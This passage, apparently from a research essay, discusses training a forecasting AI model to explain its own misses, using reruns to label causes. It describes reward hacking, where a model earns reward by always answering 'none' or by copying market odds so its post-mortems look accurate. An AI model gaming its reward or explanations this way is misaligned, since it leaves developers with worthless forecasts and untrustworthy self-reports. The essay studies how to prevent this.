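During training, the assistant writes its post-mortem without seeing the rerun results, because the training is for misses that nobody reruns. If results exist, the assistant can report them without special training. If they don't, it should give probabilities, such as an 80% chance that the market odds moved its forecast by at least five points, so that a developer can score a sample of them with the Brier score.

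The training data should include forecasts that came true, and misses for which the reruns found no large cause. Otherwise the assistant will learn to find a fault in every forecast and a large cause for every miss. The data should also balance cases where a suspected cause mattered with cases where it didn't. Zhou and colleagues tried a simplified form of Cheah and colleagues' reward on unbalanced data, in which about 79% of the model's attempts didn't depend on the suggestion. A model could earn most of the reward by always answering "none", and the score stayed near chance, at 0.51. Zhou and colleagues draw no conclusion about the original method because their version left out several parts of it.

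To test whether the assistant can explain kinds of error it hasn't seen, the developer could exclude from training every error caused by a broken search tool or a misread resolution rule, then check whether the trained assistant recognises those causes. If it blames all of these errors on overlooked evidence, it has learned a stock answer.

### Objections

Reruns take a lot of compute, and their results are noisy. Checking all 100,000 company forecasts that Mantic's agent made would take four million runs, at 40 runs each. But training needs only a sample, and 2,000 forecasts would take 80,000 runs, fewer than the agent has already made. The labels don't have to be perfect either. CREDIT scored 0.83 with one rerun per question and 0.86 with four, a difference within the margin of error.

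Forecasts are harder to label than trivia answers, though, because they usually shift by a few percentage points instead of changing outright. A developer could use a few runs to find the large causes and leave the small ones unlabelled, but this would never teach the assistant about misses that have many small causes. The list of possible causes will also be incomplete if it comes from one log. When Reber and colleagues compared nine forecasts of the same basketball game, five of them revealed only 61% of the disagreements found among all nine.

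A more serious worry is that the assistant might start making forecasts that are easy to explain. If it copied the market odds every time and said so, its post-mortems would be perfectly accurate, but its forecasts would be worthless because they would add nothing to the market odds. Something similar may have happened in Zhou and colleagues' reward experiment, where the model could earn the reward by ignoring the suggestion, which made "none" the correct account. Its share of right answers rose from 63% to 79% during training. That side effect was welcome, but a similar one could be harmful in forecasting.

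Cheah and colleagues partly avoid this by fixing the decision first and rewarding only the explanation. But the same model still produces both, so training one can change the other. A stronger safeguard is possible because CREDIT trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If the developer switches on the added weights only for post-mortems, they can't affect the forecasts. The weights used for forecasting also wouldn't be trained on the outcomes mentioned in post-mortems.

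Missing evidence is harder to label than evidence the assistant had. A developer can delete the inflation figure to test its effect, but the assistant might have read countless other documents, and hindsight makes the decisive one look obvious. A false memory is also hard to test because there is no article to remove, though the developer can add the correct fact and see whether the forecast changes. This difficulty matters because Bhaskara and colleagues found that confident false memories were the main factor in disagreements between models and prediction markets.

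Having someone who doesn't know the outcome list the possible causes reduces hindsight bias. It also helps to label separately whether the minutes would have changed the forecast and whether a careful search would have found them. But training can't teach the assistant to name a document it has never seen. At best, the assistant could learn that its searches often miss official minutes and say so.

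Finally, an outside audit may make the assistant's own account unnecessary. Zhou and colleagues calculate that a single extra answer, generated without the suggestion, would show with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97 whether the suggestion had influenced the model, compared with 0.86 for the trained Qwen3-8B. The 0.97 is slightly inflated because the extra answer was one of the four used to determine the label. After an important miss, a developer who has the saved inputs should rerun the forecast and treat the assistant's account as a list of causes to test first.

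Self-explanation is most useful when reruns are impractical. A treasurer who receives a single forecast can't rerun it, and nobody will rerun every forecast in a batch of 100,000. Zhou and colleagues also point out that some influences, such as a conversation's history, are hard to remove without changing the task. They recommend using both self-explanation and reruns when the stakes are high.

Even without reruns, a developer could train a separate model on the same labels and give it the same logs to write the post-mortems. An assistant that uses added weights for its post-mortems is already close to being a separate model. Once the labels exist, comparing the two on new misses would take little extra work. If the separate model names the causes as accurately as the assistant does, the developer can use it to write the post-mortems and train the assistant only to forecast.
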